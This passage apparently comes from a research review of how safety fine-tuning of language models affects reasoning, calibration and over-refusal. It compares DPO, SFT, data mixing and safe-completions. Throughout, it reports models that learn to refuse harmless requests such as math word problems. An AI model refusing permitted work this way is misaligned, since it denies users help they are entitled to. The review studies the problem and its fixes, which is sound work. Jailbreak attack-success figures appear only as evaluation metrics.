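The model learned to refuse nearly everything in the safety test, which contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers the whole test, the model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts without thinking and 104 with thinking, because refusing only the harmful prompts would give a rate of 90.5%. Yet its mathematics scores rose slightly, and no reasoning score fell by more than 2.8 points. The loss was larger, 4.7 points on GPQA with thinking, under a different reward that penalized refusals rather than encouraging them and included a helpfulness score.

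This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse far too often without losing much on reasoning tests. It also fits Xue and colleagues' earlier finding that reinforcement learning made a model refuse risky-sounding prompts but no GSM8K problems. In both experiments, the models trained on their own replies. DPO on a fixed set of stock refusals could still make a model refuse more kinds of prompts, as full-weight safety DPO seems to have done to Llama on MMLU. Nobody has yet shown how much of that effect came from a shortcut in the preference labels.

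## Measurements of calibration after preference tuning

A model could keep its reasoning score after preference tuning and still become overconfident. In a well-calibrated model, confidence matches accuracy, so about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right. Several groups have found worse calibration after preference tuning, but they have hardly studied safety data.

### Expected calibration error

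The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and two bins are enough:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
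|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 60 | 95% | 48 (80%) | 15 points |
| 75% or less | 40 | 55% | 24 (60%) | 5 points |

The ECE is $0.6\times15+0.4\times5=11\%$. The model is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one, but the two gaps don't cancel because the ECE uses their absolute values. If tuning raised the confidence of every answer to 95% without changing any of the answers, accuracy would stay at 72% but the ECE would rise to 23%.

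A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that guesses at random among four options, with 25% confidence each time, has an ECE of zero.

### Ways to read a model's confidence

On multiple-choice tests, researchers usually measure a model's confidence by dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of all the option letters. This ignores every other way the model could begin its reply. If a model gives 6% to A, 4% to the other letters combined and 90% to the opening of a refusal, its measured confidence in A is 60%.

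Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in a written answer by averaging its token probabilities, but the result depends on how wordy the answer is. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers to factual questions from Mistral-7B and from an SFT version that answers in full sentences. At a confidence of 95% or more, the SFT version made 13 errors and the base model made 186, but at 80% or more, the SFT version made more, 1,473 to 1,341. Full sentences include words the model could easily have replaced with others, which lowers the average even when the model is sure of the fact.

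Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence, which works even when a company hides the token probabilities. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) describes an earlier study of models with hidden probabilities, which argued that alignment may not harm calibration if researchers choose the right way to obtain confidence.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one answer count together. By this measure, a DPO version of Mistral-7B was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

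Agreement among a model's sampled answers can also stop indicating correctness after tuning. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to questions that tuned models had got wrong with high confidence, the models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. A score based on agreement ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 78% of the time for base models, but only 51% of the time for tuned models, which is about chance level.

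### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured the calibration of four models, three tuned with DPO and one they list as an RLHF model. On 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other knowledge tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.22% to 20.10%. They chose these models partly for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent, so the range isn't typical of all preference-tuned models.

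One proposed cause of miscalibration after preference tuning is preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. The DPO loss shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, and let $h$ be the change in the log-odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ relative to the reference model. Averaged over the votes, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)=0.7$, which means $h\approx0.85/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, $h$ is about 8.5, so training multiplies the odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ by about 4,800. If the reference model found the two answers equally likely, the trained model gives $y_w$ 99.98% of their combined probability. With ordinary supervised training on the winners of the same votes, the loss is lowest when that share is 70%.

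According to Xiao and colleagues, preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. This fits the overconfidence they measured, but they did not vary the amount of collapse to test whether it was the cause.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

To repair the models, Xiao and colleagues used SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the same three tests, each paired with its correct letter, a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They compared it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its top answer.

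| Model | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu) | 19.53% | 11.26% | 2.39% | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.22% | 5.98% | 3.79% | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.55% | 6.65% | 5.44% | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.10% | 8.02% | 6.51% | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Temperature scaling removed 42 to 60% of the error without retraining, so a large part of the problem was that confidence was consistently too high. Similarly, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions but had an ECE of only 4.8% after a fitted correction.

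The advantage of fine-tuning also depends on the measure. Xiao and colleagues calculated a second error measure, which uses the probability of every option, not just the chosen one. By that measure, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning for all four models on these questions. On the science test ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, temperature scaling also had a slightly lower ECE for two of the models.

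A second version of the method trained the model on the text of the questions as well as the answers. This raised accuracy on the three training tests to between 60% and 85%, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about the same as with the simpler version. To control the expected calibration error (ECE), the method repeatedly sorted questions into bins by confidence and trained the model's confidence towards each bin's accuracy. Training with this calibration term alone reduced the model's ECE almost to zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

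### Confident errors at each stage of training

Huang and colleagues tested the public models from each stage of the Tülu 3 recipe on 22,267 factual questions. They looked at wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%, which a confidence filter would miss.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% (63) | 4% |
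| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

The final model made more than thirteen times as many confident errors as the base model, counting wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. Much of the increase came from the final model giving confident answers about four times as often. But 13% of those answers were wrong, which is too many for that level of confidence, so calibration did get worse. DPO more than doubled the number of confident errors. RLVR then added more, although it rewards correct answers and uses no preference labels.

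The prompt also affects how many confident errors a tuned model makes. For LLaMA-3-8B, confident errors rose from 18 in the base model to 637 in the tuned model with its chat format, but the tuned model made only 108 with a plain question-and-answer prompt. Only about 15% of the increase remained without the chat format, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B and 51% for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights cause most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for every model. Even without the chat format, the prompts weren't identical, since the base models also saw two solved examples.

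In a separate experiment, the group ran DPO on Tülu 3's SFT model and counted 102 confident errors after one epoch and 132 after two. They give no count from before DPO under the same conditions, so the increase measures the effect of the second epoch rather than of DPO as a whole. With a modified loss that stops rewarding a pair once its margin reaches a limit, the counts were 91 and 94.

In a Mistral-7B run that includes a baseline, the instruction-tuned model made 1,615 confident errors before DPO, 1,630 after one epoch and 2,409 after eight. The count also depended on $\beta$. After one epoch, the model made 1,701 errors at $\beta=0.05$ but 1,595 at $\beta=0.2$, slightly fewer than before training. A short DPO run that stays close to the reference model may therefore do little harm to calibration.

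### Training preference and confidence together

Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to prevent miscalibration by adding a calibration term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}(y_w)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}(y_l)\big]$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. At each token of the preferred answer, let $p^*$ be the probability of the token in the training text, $p'$ that of its strongest rival, and $c$ the larger of the two, which is the model's confidence. The calibration term averages the following over all tokens:

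$$\tilde z\,(1-c)+(1-\tilde z)\,c,\qquad \tilde z=\sigma(p^*-p')$$

$\tilde z$ is a proxy for the chance that the model's top token is correct. If the training token has a probability of 0.3 and the competing token 0.6, $\tilde z$ is about 0.43. Because this is below one half, the loss falls as the model becomes less confident. If the training token has the higher probability, the loss falls as confidence rises. For the rejected answer, $1-\tilde z$ replaces $\tilde z$. The expression is linear in $c$ for any fixed $\tilde z$, so it pushes confidence up or down rather than towards a value that matches $\tilde z$.

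Parikh and colleagues tested the new loss on Qwen3-4B with five classification and multiple-choice datasets. Compared with plain DPO, it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.22 to 7.61 points and changed accuracy by −1.33 to +3.16 points. ECE was still between 15% and 26%.

Their results also show that DPO doesn't always harm calibration much. Compared with SFT, plain DPO raised the ECE by 0.02 to 1.55 points on four datasets and lowered it by 2.27 points on the fifth, so the average hardly changed. The SFT models already had an ECE of 22 to 28%. When the group trained on MMLU and tested on the other datasets, DPO raised the average ECE by about 2 points. None of these runs tested safety data separately.

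### The earlier disagreement

The concern goes back to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. According to Xiao and colleagues' description, the pretrained model was well calibrated and RLHF made its calibration worse. GPT-4 could still be well calibrated on some tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an exam answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. But these are two different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

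*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the stages of training separately. SFT on instructions made LLaMA-7B less well calibrated, and more epochs generally made it worse, though the damage was smaller with LoRA. PPO with a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings of general answers then caused no significant further harm. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't harm calibration in general, because the PPO run also used LoRA and started from a model that SFT had already made overconfident.

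A year later, Oh and Hwang compared pretrained models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions. The ECE fell after tuning in some cases, such as for OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When they read confidence from the option letters and used a stricter measure that checks the probability of every option, calibration was worse after tuning for every model and task. When they instead read confidence from the least likely token in each option, the error on the stricter measure fell in four cases.

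The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Zhu and colleagues measured what PPO added after SFT, while Oh and Hwang measured the combined effect of all the tuning. Neither study used separate safety and helpfulness runs.

### Safety labels compared with helpfulness labels

No published study appears to have trained one model for safety and another for helpfulness and compared their calibration, so the claim that safety tuning harms calibration more seems untested. The closest experiment is by Huang and colleagues, who compared UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF and also measured the calibration of Mistral-7B-Instruct before and after DPO.

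| Training data | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,615 | 35.69% |
| UltraFeedback | 1,630 | 37.71% |
| HH-RLHF | 1,718 | 36.23% |

Tuning on HH-RLHF produced more confident errors than tuning on UltraFeedback, but UltraFeedback raised the ECE more, so which dataset harmed calibration more depends on the measure. Another UltraFeedback run with apparently the same settings gave 1,641 confident errors, which suggests that the larger increase after HH-RLHF is more than noise. The ECE figures are less reliable, because another table in the paper gives 28.2% for what seems to be the same UltraFeedback run. HH-RLHF also mixes helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, so even a clear difference couldn't be attributed to safety labels.

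Safety tuning may harm calibration more than helpfulness tuning does, for two reasons. Safety pairs can have very large margins, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, and if large margins make a model favour one option too strongly on other tasks, such data should increase overconfidence. Refusals are also highly uniform, which may matter because Zhu and colleagues found that SFT on Alpaca, whose answers resemble one another, harmed calibration more than SFT on a more varied set of volunteer-written conversations. They suspect the lack of variety was responsible, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

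However, HH-RLHF had much smaller training margins than UltraFeedback but led to more confident errors, so large margins can't be the whole explanation. Very easy pairs also soon stop affecting the weights. Helpfulness tuning acts more directly on factual answers than safety tuning does. If annotators prefer assertive replies, helpfulness tuning can reward confidence on the kind of questions used in calibration tests, while training a model to refuse harmful requests teaches it little about how sure to sound on a history question.

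*Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models* (Kumar, 2024) found that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on safe replies barely changed the probabilities a Llama model assigned to its trivia answers. This suggests that safety training need not make a model overconfident, but the study didn't use preference tuning, calculate expected calibration error, or train a model for helpfulness as a comparison.

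### Confidence and the decision to refuse

A model that refuses too often isn't necessarily miscalibrated. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is at least a threshold $\tau$ of 90%. If it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, it is calibrated at that level, but it will refuse those questions even though it could probably answer them. Lowering $\tau$ to 80% fixes this without changing its confidence estimates. An overconfident model has a different problem. If it is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time, it will answer questions that the 90% threshold should have excluded.

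Safety refusals also depend on judging whether the request is harmful rather than whether the answer is right. A model can be almost certain how to "kill" a Python process and still refuse to explain it. Xue and colleagues studied such errors about harm when they traced over-refusal to harmless words in the training prompts. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports that some RLHF methods made models refuse harmless factual questions more often than its own method did, and suggests that the training optimized harmlessness too far. These refusals don't show whether the models' confidence in their answers had changed.

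Refusals can still distort a calibration score. In the two-bin example, if the model refused all 40 questions in the lower bin and researchers excluded those questions, the ECE would rise from 11% to 15% even though no confidence estimate had changed. If researchers instead scored refusals as wrong answers, a stock apology with a token probability of 99% would count as a confident error, even though it makes no false claim.

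Refusals probably had little effect on the confident-error counts above. Huang and colleagues had two annotators check 500 of the tuned models' errors, and they found that 98.6% were real factual mistakes. A model trained heavily on refusals could give very different results, so a comparison of safety and helpfulness tuning would need the same check.

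## Trials of data mixing and of replacing refusals

If the contents of safety data cause the losses in reasoning, developers should be able to reduce those losses without changing the training algorithm. They could add harmless requests paired with helpful answers to the safety data, or keep the harmful requests but replace the refusals with more useful replies. Researchers have tried both, but only some tested reasoning afterwards.

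### How much general data, and which kind

Mou and colleagues used SFT to train all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five mixtures of safety and general data. Each mixture combined 4,000 jailbreak prompts and safe replies with 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 or 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of GPT-4's answers to many kinds of language task. As the general share rose from one half to five-sixths, the models kept more of their general ability but gained less safety. The number of safety examples stayed the same, so a shortage of refusals can't explain the weaker safety. More likely, thousands of examples of doing what the prompt asks partly counteracted the refusals.

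The group also compared three general datasets. LIMA is a small, carefully chosen set of human-written answers, and UltraChat contains long conversations generated by a chat model. Mixing in LIMA improved safety the most but also reduced general ability the most, while OpenOrca reduced general ability the least and improved safety less than LIMA did. But the researchers used only about 1,000 examples from LIMA and 10,000 from each of the other two. LIMA therefore made up about 20% of its mixture, compared with 71% for each of the others, and this difference alone could explain its result. The comparison between OpenOrca and UltraChat is more informative because the amounts were equal. Many OpenOrca tasks resemble test questions, so they may have given the models practice at answering in the expected form.

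For their main experiments, Mou and colleagues added 12,000 general examples to the 4,000 safety examples. The general examples came from OpenOrca for SFT and were pairs from the helpful half of HH-RLHF for DPO. Each arrow in the table goes from the score after training on safety data alone to the score after training on the mixture, and the number in brackets is the score before either kind of training. The unsafe column averages the group's three jailbreak tests.

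| Model and method | Unsafe replies (%) | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 0.1 → 6.9 (37.0) | 67.22 → 68.84 (70.43) | 60.4 → 61.4 (71.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.0 → 7.2 (17.9) | 9.34 → 63.41 (54.48) | 32.6 → 42.0 (45.8) |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 0.0 → 12.8 (53.5) | 6.25 → 55.50 (56.81) | 0.4 → 14.4 (10.0) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SFT | 0.1 → 6.3 (21.9) | 45.18 → 74.68 (75.49) | 59.4 → 65.4 (74.8) |
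| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 6.7 → 17.4 (37.0) | 69.98 → 70.50 (70.43) | 66.4 → 69.2 (71.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 3.7 → 16.6 (17.9) | 11.83 → 54.98 (54.48) | 45.8 → 47.4 (45.8) |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.1 → 17.3 (53.5) | 0.16 → 53.04 (56.81) | 0.6 → 11.4 (10.0) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 5.1 → 9.5 (21.9) | 68.79 → 71.40 (75.49) | 74.0 → 73.8 (74.8) |

With DPO, adding the helpfulness pairs raised Llama's MMLU score from 11.83 to 54.98, slightly above its starting score. Chat answers are unlikely to have retaught the model so much, so the recovery is further evidence that most of the original drop came from refusals and badly formatted answers. Qwen2.5-7B's gain on MATH-500, from 66.4 to 69.2, is a difference of 14 problems and could be due to chance.

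The mixture removed almost all of Llama's safety gain from DPO. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 21.15% of the time, compared with 18.30% before any safety training. The other three models kept roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their gain. Helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF may be a poor choice for this purpose, because Bhandari and colleagues found that training on them alone made a Llama model less likely to prefer harmless answers.

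In the SFT runs, the mixture fixed most of the MMLU losses but not the Qwen models' mathematics losses. Both models still solved nearly 50 fewer MATH-500 problems than before training. OpenOrca may have caused part of this loss by teaching the models to write solutions in GPT-4's style instead of their own. A run on OpenOrca alone would show how much, but the group doesn't report one.

### More training and smaller losses

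The mixtures contained four times as much data as the safety sets, and Mou and colleagues used the same number of epochs for both, so the models trained on four times as many examples with the mixtures. Their weights also changed more, yet they generally lost less ability. The losses therefore can't be explained by the amount of training and the size of the weight changes alone, and what the examples teach also matters.

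Mistral's MATH-500 score ended above its starting point with both methods, which suggests that the mixture may also have taught the models something new. A better score after mixing can therefore reflect both less damage from the safety data and gains from the general data. To separate these effects, researchers would need to train on the general data with and without the safety examples.

### Why a few harmless examples can beat thousands

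Zhang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with SFT on 1,000 safe replies to harmful requests, with and without 100 risky-sounding but harmless XSTest questions that R1 had answered. Adding only these 100 examples cut the refusal rate on 150 other harmless XSTest prompts from as high as 54.7% to between 6.7% and 12.0%, depending on the kind of safety reply. Attack success rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%, which is at most 11 successes in 150 attempts.

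The model's scores on mathematics and programming stayed close to their starting level with or without the harmless questions, so there was little loss for mixing to reverse. The drop in over-refusal may be larger than it would be on questions from other sources, because the training and test questions came from the same collection.

Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca. They had traced over-refusal to harmless words in the harmful training prompts, so they built the 248 examples by removing the harmful intent from those prompts. The arrows in this table go from Alpaca to the 248 matched examples.

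| Model and method | Refusals on GSM8K (%) | Refusals on OR-Bench, hard (%) | Attack success on SorryBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 uncensored, SFT | 95.75 → 0.99 | 99.85 → 59.21 | 1.36 → 7.95 |
| Qwen2.5 uncensored, SFT | 30.4 → 0 | 99.55 → 51.55 | 0.45 → 4.85 |
| Llama 2, SFT with a compliant opening | 51.18 → 0.99 | 99.85 → 55.34 | 18.22 → 25.11 |
| Llama 3 uncensored, reinforcement learning | 0 → 0 | 98.48 → 57.09 | 8.22 → 25.33 |

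The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals on GSM8K, but the models still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the starting level, but after ordinary SFT, refusals stayed at or above that level on all five of their harmless test sets. Safety declined modestly with SFT and much more with reinforcement learning, where attack success tripled.

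One possible explanation of why so few examples can have such a large effect involves the refusal margin, which is positive when a refusal is more likely than a helpful answer. Suppose a borderline prompt has a margin of −3, which makes a helpful answer about 20 times as likely as a refusal. Suppose also that 250 harmful examples each raise the margin by 0.02, for a total of 5, and that the effects simply add up. If 22,000 general examples each lower it by 0.00005, they lower it by only 1.1 in total. The margin is then 0.9, which makes a refusal about two and a half times as likely as a helpful answer. If 248 matched examples are used instead and each lowers the margin by 0.02, they lower it by almost 5 in total and nearly restore its original value.

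These numbers are made up, but a general example should indeed have a smaller effect, because its gradient is less similar to that of a borderline prompt and the model already answers most general requests readily.

In another test, Xue and colleagues loosened the match to the harmful prompts by replacing the 248 examples with versions that could drop one detail from the original prompt. Refusals on Koala, a set of ordinary chat requests, rose from 21.11% to 54.56%, close to the 57.22% they had measured with Alpaca. Attack success on SorryBench fell from 7.95% to 3.46%. The close match therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in refusals, and also for the loss of safety.

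Similarity doesn't easily explain the GSM8K result, though. The examples about retrieving office documents have little in common with grade-school word problems, but they prevented refusals on GSM8K far better than Alpaca did. Xue and colleagues suggest that words such as "inject" and "drop" are dangerous in one setting and plainly harmless in another. This may apply to their database queries but hardly to word problems.

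The two datasets may also have taught different rules. Alpaca's instructions differ from the harmful prompts in topic, wording and style, so a model can fit the training data by answering only prompts that look like Alpaca's and refusing the rest. When each harmful prompt has a harmless near-copy, harmful intent is the most useful remaining difference for telling them apart. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

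### A test with the same harmful prompts

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, more carefully isolated the effect of mixing. They sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was safe. They kept the 2,388 prompts that drew both safe and unsafe answers, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. They then fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half, using SFT with LoRA.

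The mixed versions alternated the same harmful prompts, in the same order, with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as elaborate role-play with an innocent request. The answers to these also came from the model. A control run used only ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training data | Attack success on WildJailbreak (%) | Refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts (%) | Refusals of plain harmless prompts (%) |
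|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Hardest, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random harmful prompts | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Random, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse about a third of plain harmless requests. The control run shows that further training in general did not cause this. Data mixing roughly halved these refusals and cut refusals of jailbreak-like prompts by 35 to 49 percentage points, but attack success rose by 3 to 5 points. The pattern also held in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, although the versions trained on mixed data still refused 52 to 66% of the jailbreak-like prompts, compared with 14.3% before training.

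With mixing, using the hardest harmful prompts instead of random ones made the model safer, but it also refused more of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues argue that the harmless prompts should look like jailbreaks, because ordinary ones don't cover the cases where models over-refuse. They didn't test mixing in ordinary harmless prompts instead, so their data support mixing but don't establish that jailbreak-like harmless prompts work best.

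Training on harmful prompts alone caused severe over-refusal, even though the model itself wrote all the training answers. Rewriting safety data in a model's own words reduced reasoning losses in experiments by Xie and colleagues, but training on familiar wording evidently doesn't teach a model which requests are harmless.

### What mixing achieves

The studies differ in what they measured after training, so evidence of fewer refusals is not always evidence of better reasoning.

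| Study | Training method | Harmless data added | Outcomes besides safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | SFT and DPO, all weights | 4,000–20,000 general examples | Mathematics, knowledge, programming |
| Zhang and colleagues | SFT | 100 risky-sounding questions | Mathematics, programming, refusals |
| Xue and colleagues | SFT and reinforcement learning | 248 matched examples | Refusals only, including on GSM8K |
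| Gupta and colleagues | SFT with LoRA | One jailbreak-like prompt per harmful prompt | Refusals only |

Adding suitable harmless examples reduced over-refusal in all three studies that measured it. The evidence on reasoning is less consistent. Mixing in harmless data restored MMLU scores that had collapsed, but the two Qwen models still had large losses in mathematics after SFT. Mixing also usually reduced safety. The reduction was small in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, but in the Llama DPO run it erased nearly the whole safety gain. Developers therefore need to choose harmless examples that address the kinds of prompt their model wrongly refuses, and test safety again after adding them.

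In reinforcement learning, developers can also mix data by rewarding harmful and harmless prompts differently. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that when a model was trained on harmful prompts with only a safety reward, its reasoning deteriorated and it refused even harmless or ambiguous requests. The researchers then kept the safety reward for harmful prompts and added ordinary requests from UltraFeedback with a separate helpfulness reward, which gave a better balance between safety and refusals. Adding harmless prompts that sound harmful reduced unnecessary refusals further. The training needed only new prompts, because the model wrote its own answers.

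### Safe-completions

Mixing harmless examples into safety data still trains the model to copy refusals on the harmful ones. OpenAI changed the training goal with a method it calls safe-completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusal training makes a model judge the user's intent when it should judge what its answer would reveal. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about electrically igniting a fireworks material, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

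Training starts with SFT on examples of three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests in full, gives only general and non-actionable guidance when details would be dangerous, and refuses with a brief reason and alternatives when it can't safely help even in part. The larger change comes in reinforcement learning, where two reward models score each reply between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ falls with the severity of any policy violation, and the helpfulness score $h$ measures how well the reply serves the user. The reward is

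$$r=h\times s$$

A reply can score well on helpfulness by doing the task or by explaining a refusal and suggesting useful alternatives. Suppose a dangerous answer has helpfulness $h=1$ and safety $s=0$, a bare refusal has $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and a refusal with good alternatives has $h=0.6$ and $s=1$. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6. If OpenAI had averaged the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 0.5 and the bare refusal 0.55, so training would barely distinguish the two. If the reward measured only safety, the bare refusal would tie with the refusal that offers good alternatives.

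Yuan and colleagues tested this by comparing two models with the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. One learned refusals and the other learned safe-completions. They gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had a reasoning model grade four replies to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the request could be legitimate or harmful, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones.

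On malicious prompts, its safe replies also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which scores a bare refusal lowest and a reply with safety information or good alternatives higher. Gains on harmless and dual-use prompts were small but statistically significant.

Human reviewers compared the two models on up to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, with the rest tied. However, automatic grading found that the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious prompts about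 illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think these failures were probably less serious.

OpenAI also used safe-completions to train GPT-5 Thinking, which was safer and more helpful than o3 in the same tests. That comparison is weaker evidence of the method's effect because the two models also differed in architecture, training data and overall ability.

The controlled experiment is strong evidence that a model can be more useful on sensitive prompts without becoming less safe overall. But the report gives no mathematics or general knowledge scores, so it doesn't show whether safe-completions reduce the safety tax. Rewarding useful replies removes one reason to learn a uniform apology, which might make refusals less likely to spread to other tasks. Comparing the experiment's two models on those tasks would be a good way to check this, since OpenAI kept the rest of their training the same.

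### Self-reframing distillation

A model can also write its own replacements for refusals. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, assume that many chat models already know how to give a safe and useful answer but don't do so when a request sounds harmful. Their method has four steps:

1. The model rewrites a sensitive prompt to keep the likely legitimate need and remove the harmful content. It follows guidelines based on moral philosophy, such as John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting a person's freedom.
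2. The model revises its original answer to serve the need expressed in the new prompt.
3. A separate judge model compares the two answers, and the researchers keep the revision only if the judge finds it more helpful.
4. The researchers use SFT with LoRA to train the model to give the revised answer directly to the original prompt.

They tested seven models on prompts they had held out from training and compared each model's answers before and after.

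| Model | New answer more helpful (%) | Original more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1 | 16.4 |
| Phi-4 | 64.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.4 | 23.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.2 | 60.8 |

Five models improved and both Mistral models got worse. Manoranjan and colleagues suggest that the Mistral family is harder to steer. Mistral-7B also tended to repeat its original answer when asked to revise it, which would leave it with few good examples to learn from.

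The judge, Gemma 4 31B, both selected the training answers and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. Two other judges agreed with it on 74 to 92% of helpfulness comparisons for four of the models. Gemma matched the human majority on about three-quarters of a sample of 50 comparisons.

For each of the six models with listed results, the new answers tied with the originals on harmlessness at least 91% of the time. This only shows that the training didn't make the models much more harmful. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the trained Mistral-7B complied 38.8% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 24.3%, while both Qwen models complied no more than 1% of the time. Manoranjan and colleagues don't list the rates from before training, so it isn't clear how much the method changed them.

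The researchers also trained the models on revisions written by Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger model. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 83.4% with these revisions, below the 89.7% with its own. Phi-4 did better with the larger model's revisions, at 74.2% compared with 64.5% with its own.

The new method also gave more helpful answers than DPO on HH-RLHF for six of the seven models. But the DPO runs used a learning rate 200 times lower, and they used general conversations instead of revised answers to sensitive prompts, so this isn't a fair test of SFT against preference tuning.

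Before any fine-tuning, the group tested the rewriting steps on prompts that varied in harmfulness. Averaged over the seven models, the revised answer won 63.4% of comparisons and lost 21.4% on the most harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, it won 31.9% and lost 32.0%. Rewriting therefore helps most where the model would otherwise refuse, and does nothing on average for requests it already answers. The researchers didn't test mathematics or science, but these results give little reason to expect rewriting to improve scores there unless the model had been refusing the questions.

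## Trials of regularization and restricted weight updates

Developers can also keep the safety data unchanged and limit how training changes the model. They can penalize movement away from the starting model, train only some of the weights, or remove the part of each update that would harm general tasks. These restrictions also help identify which changes damage reasoning. If blocking one part of the update preserves reasoning and the model still becomes just as safe, that part probably caused the loss. But a restriction can also preserve reasoning by making the model learn less about safety, so the fairest comparisons are between models that end up about equally safe.

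### Staying close to the starting model

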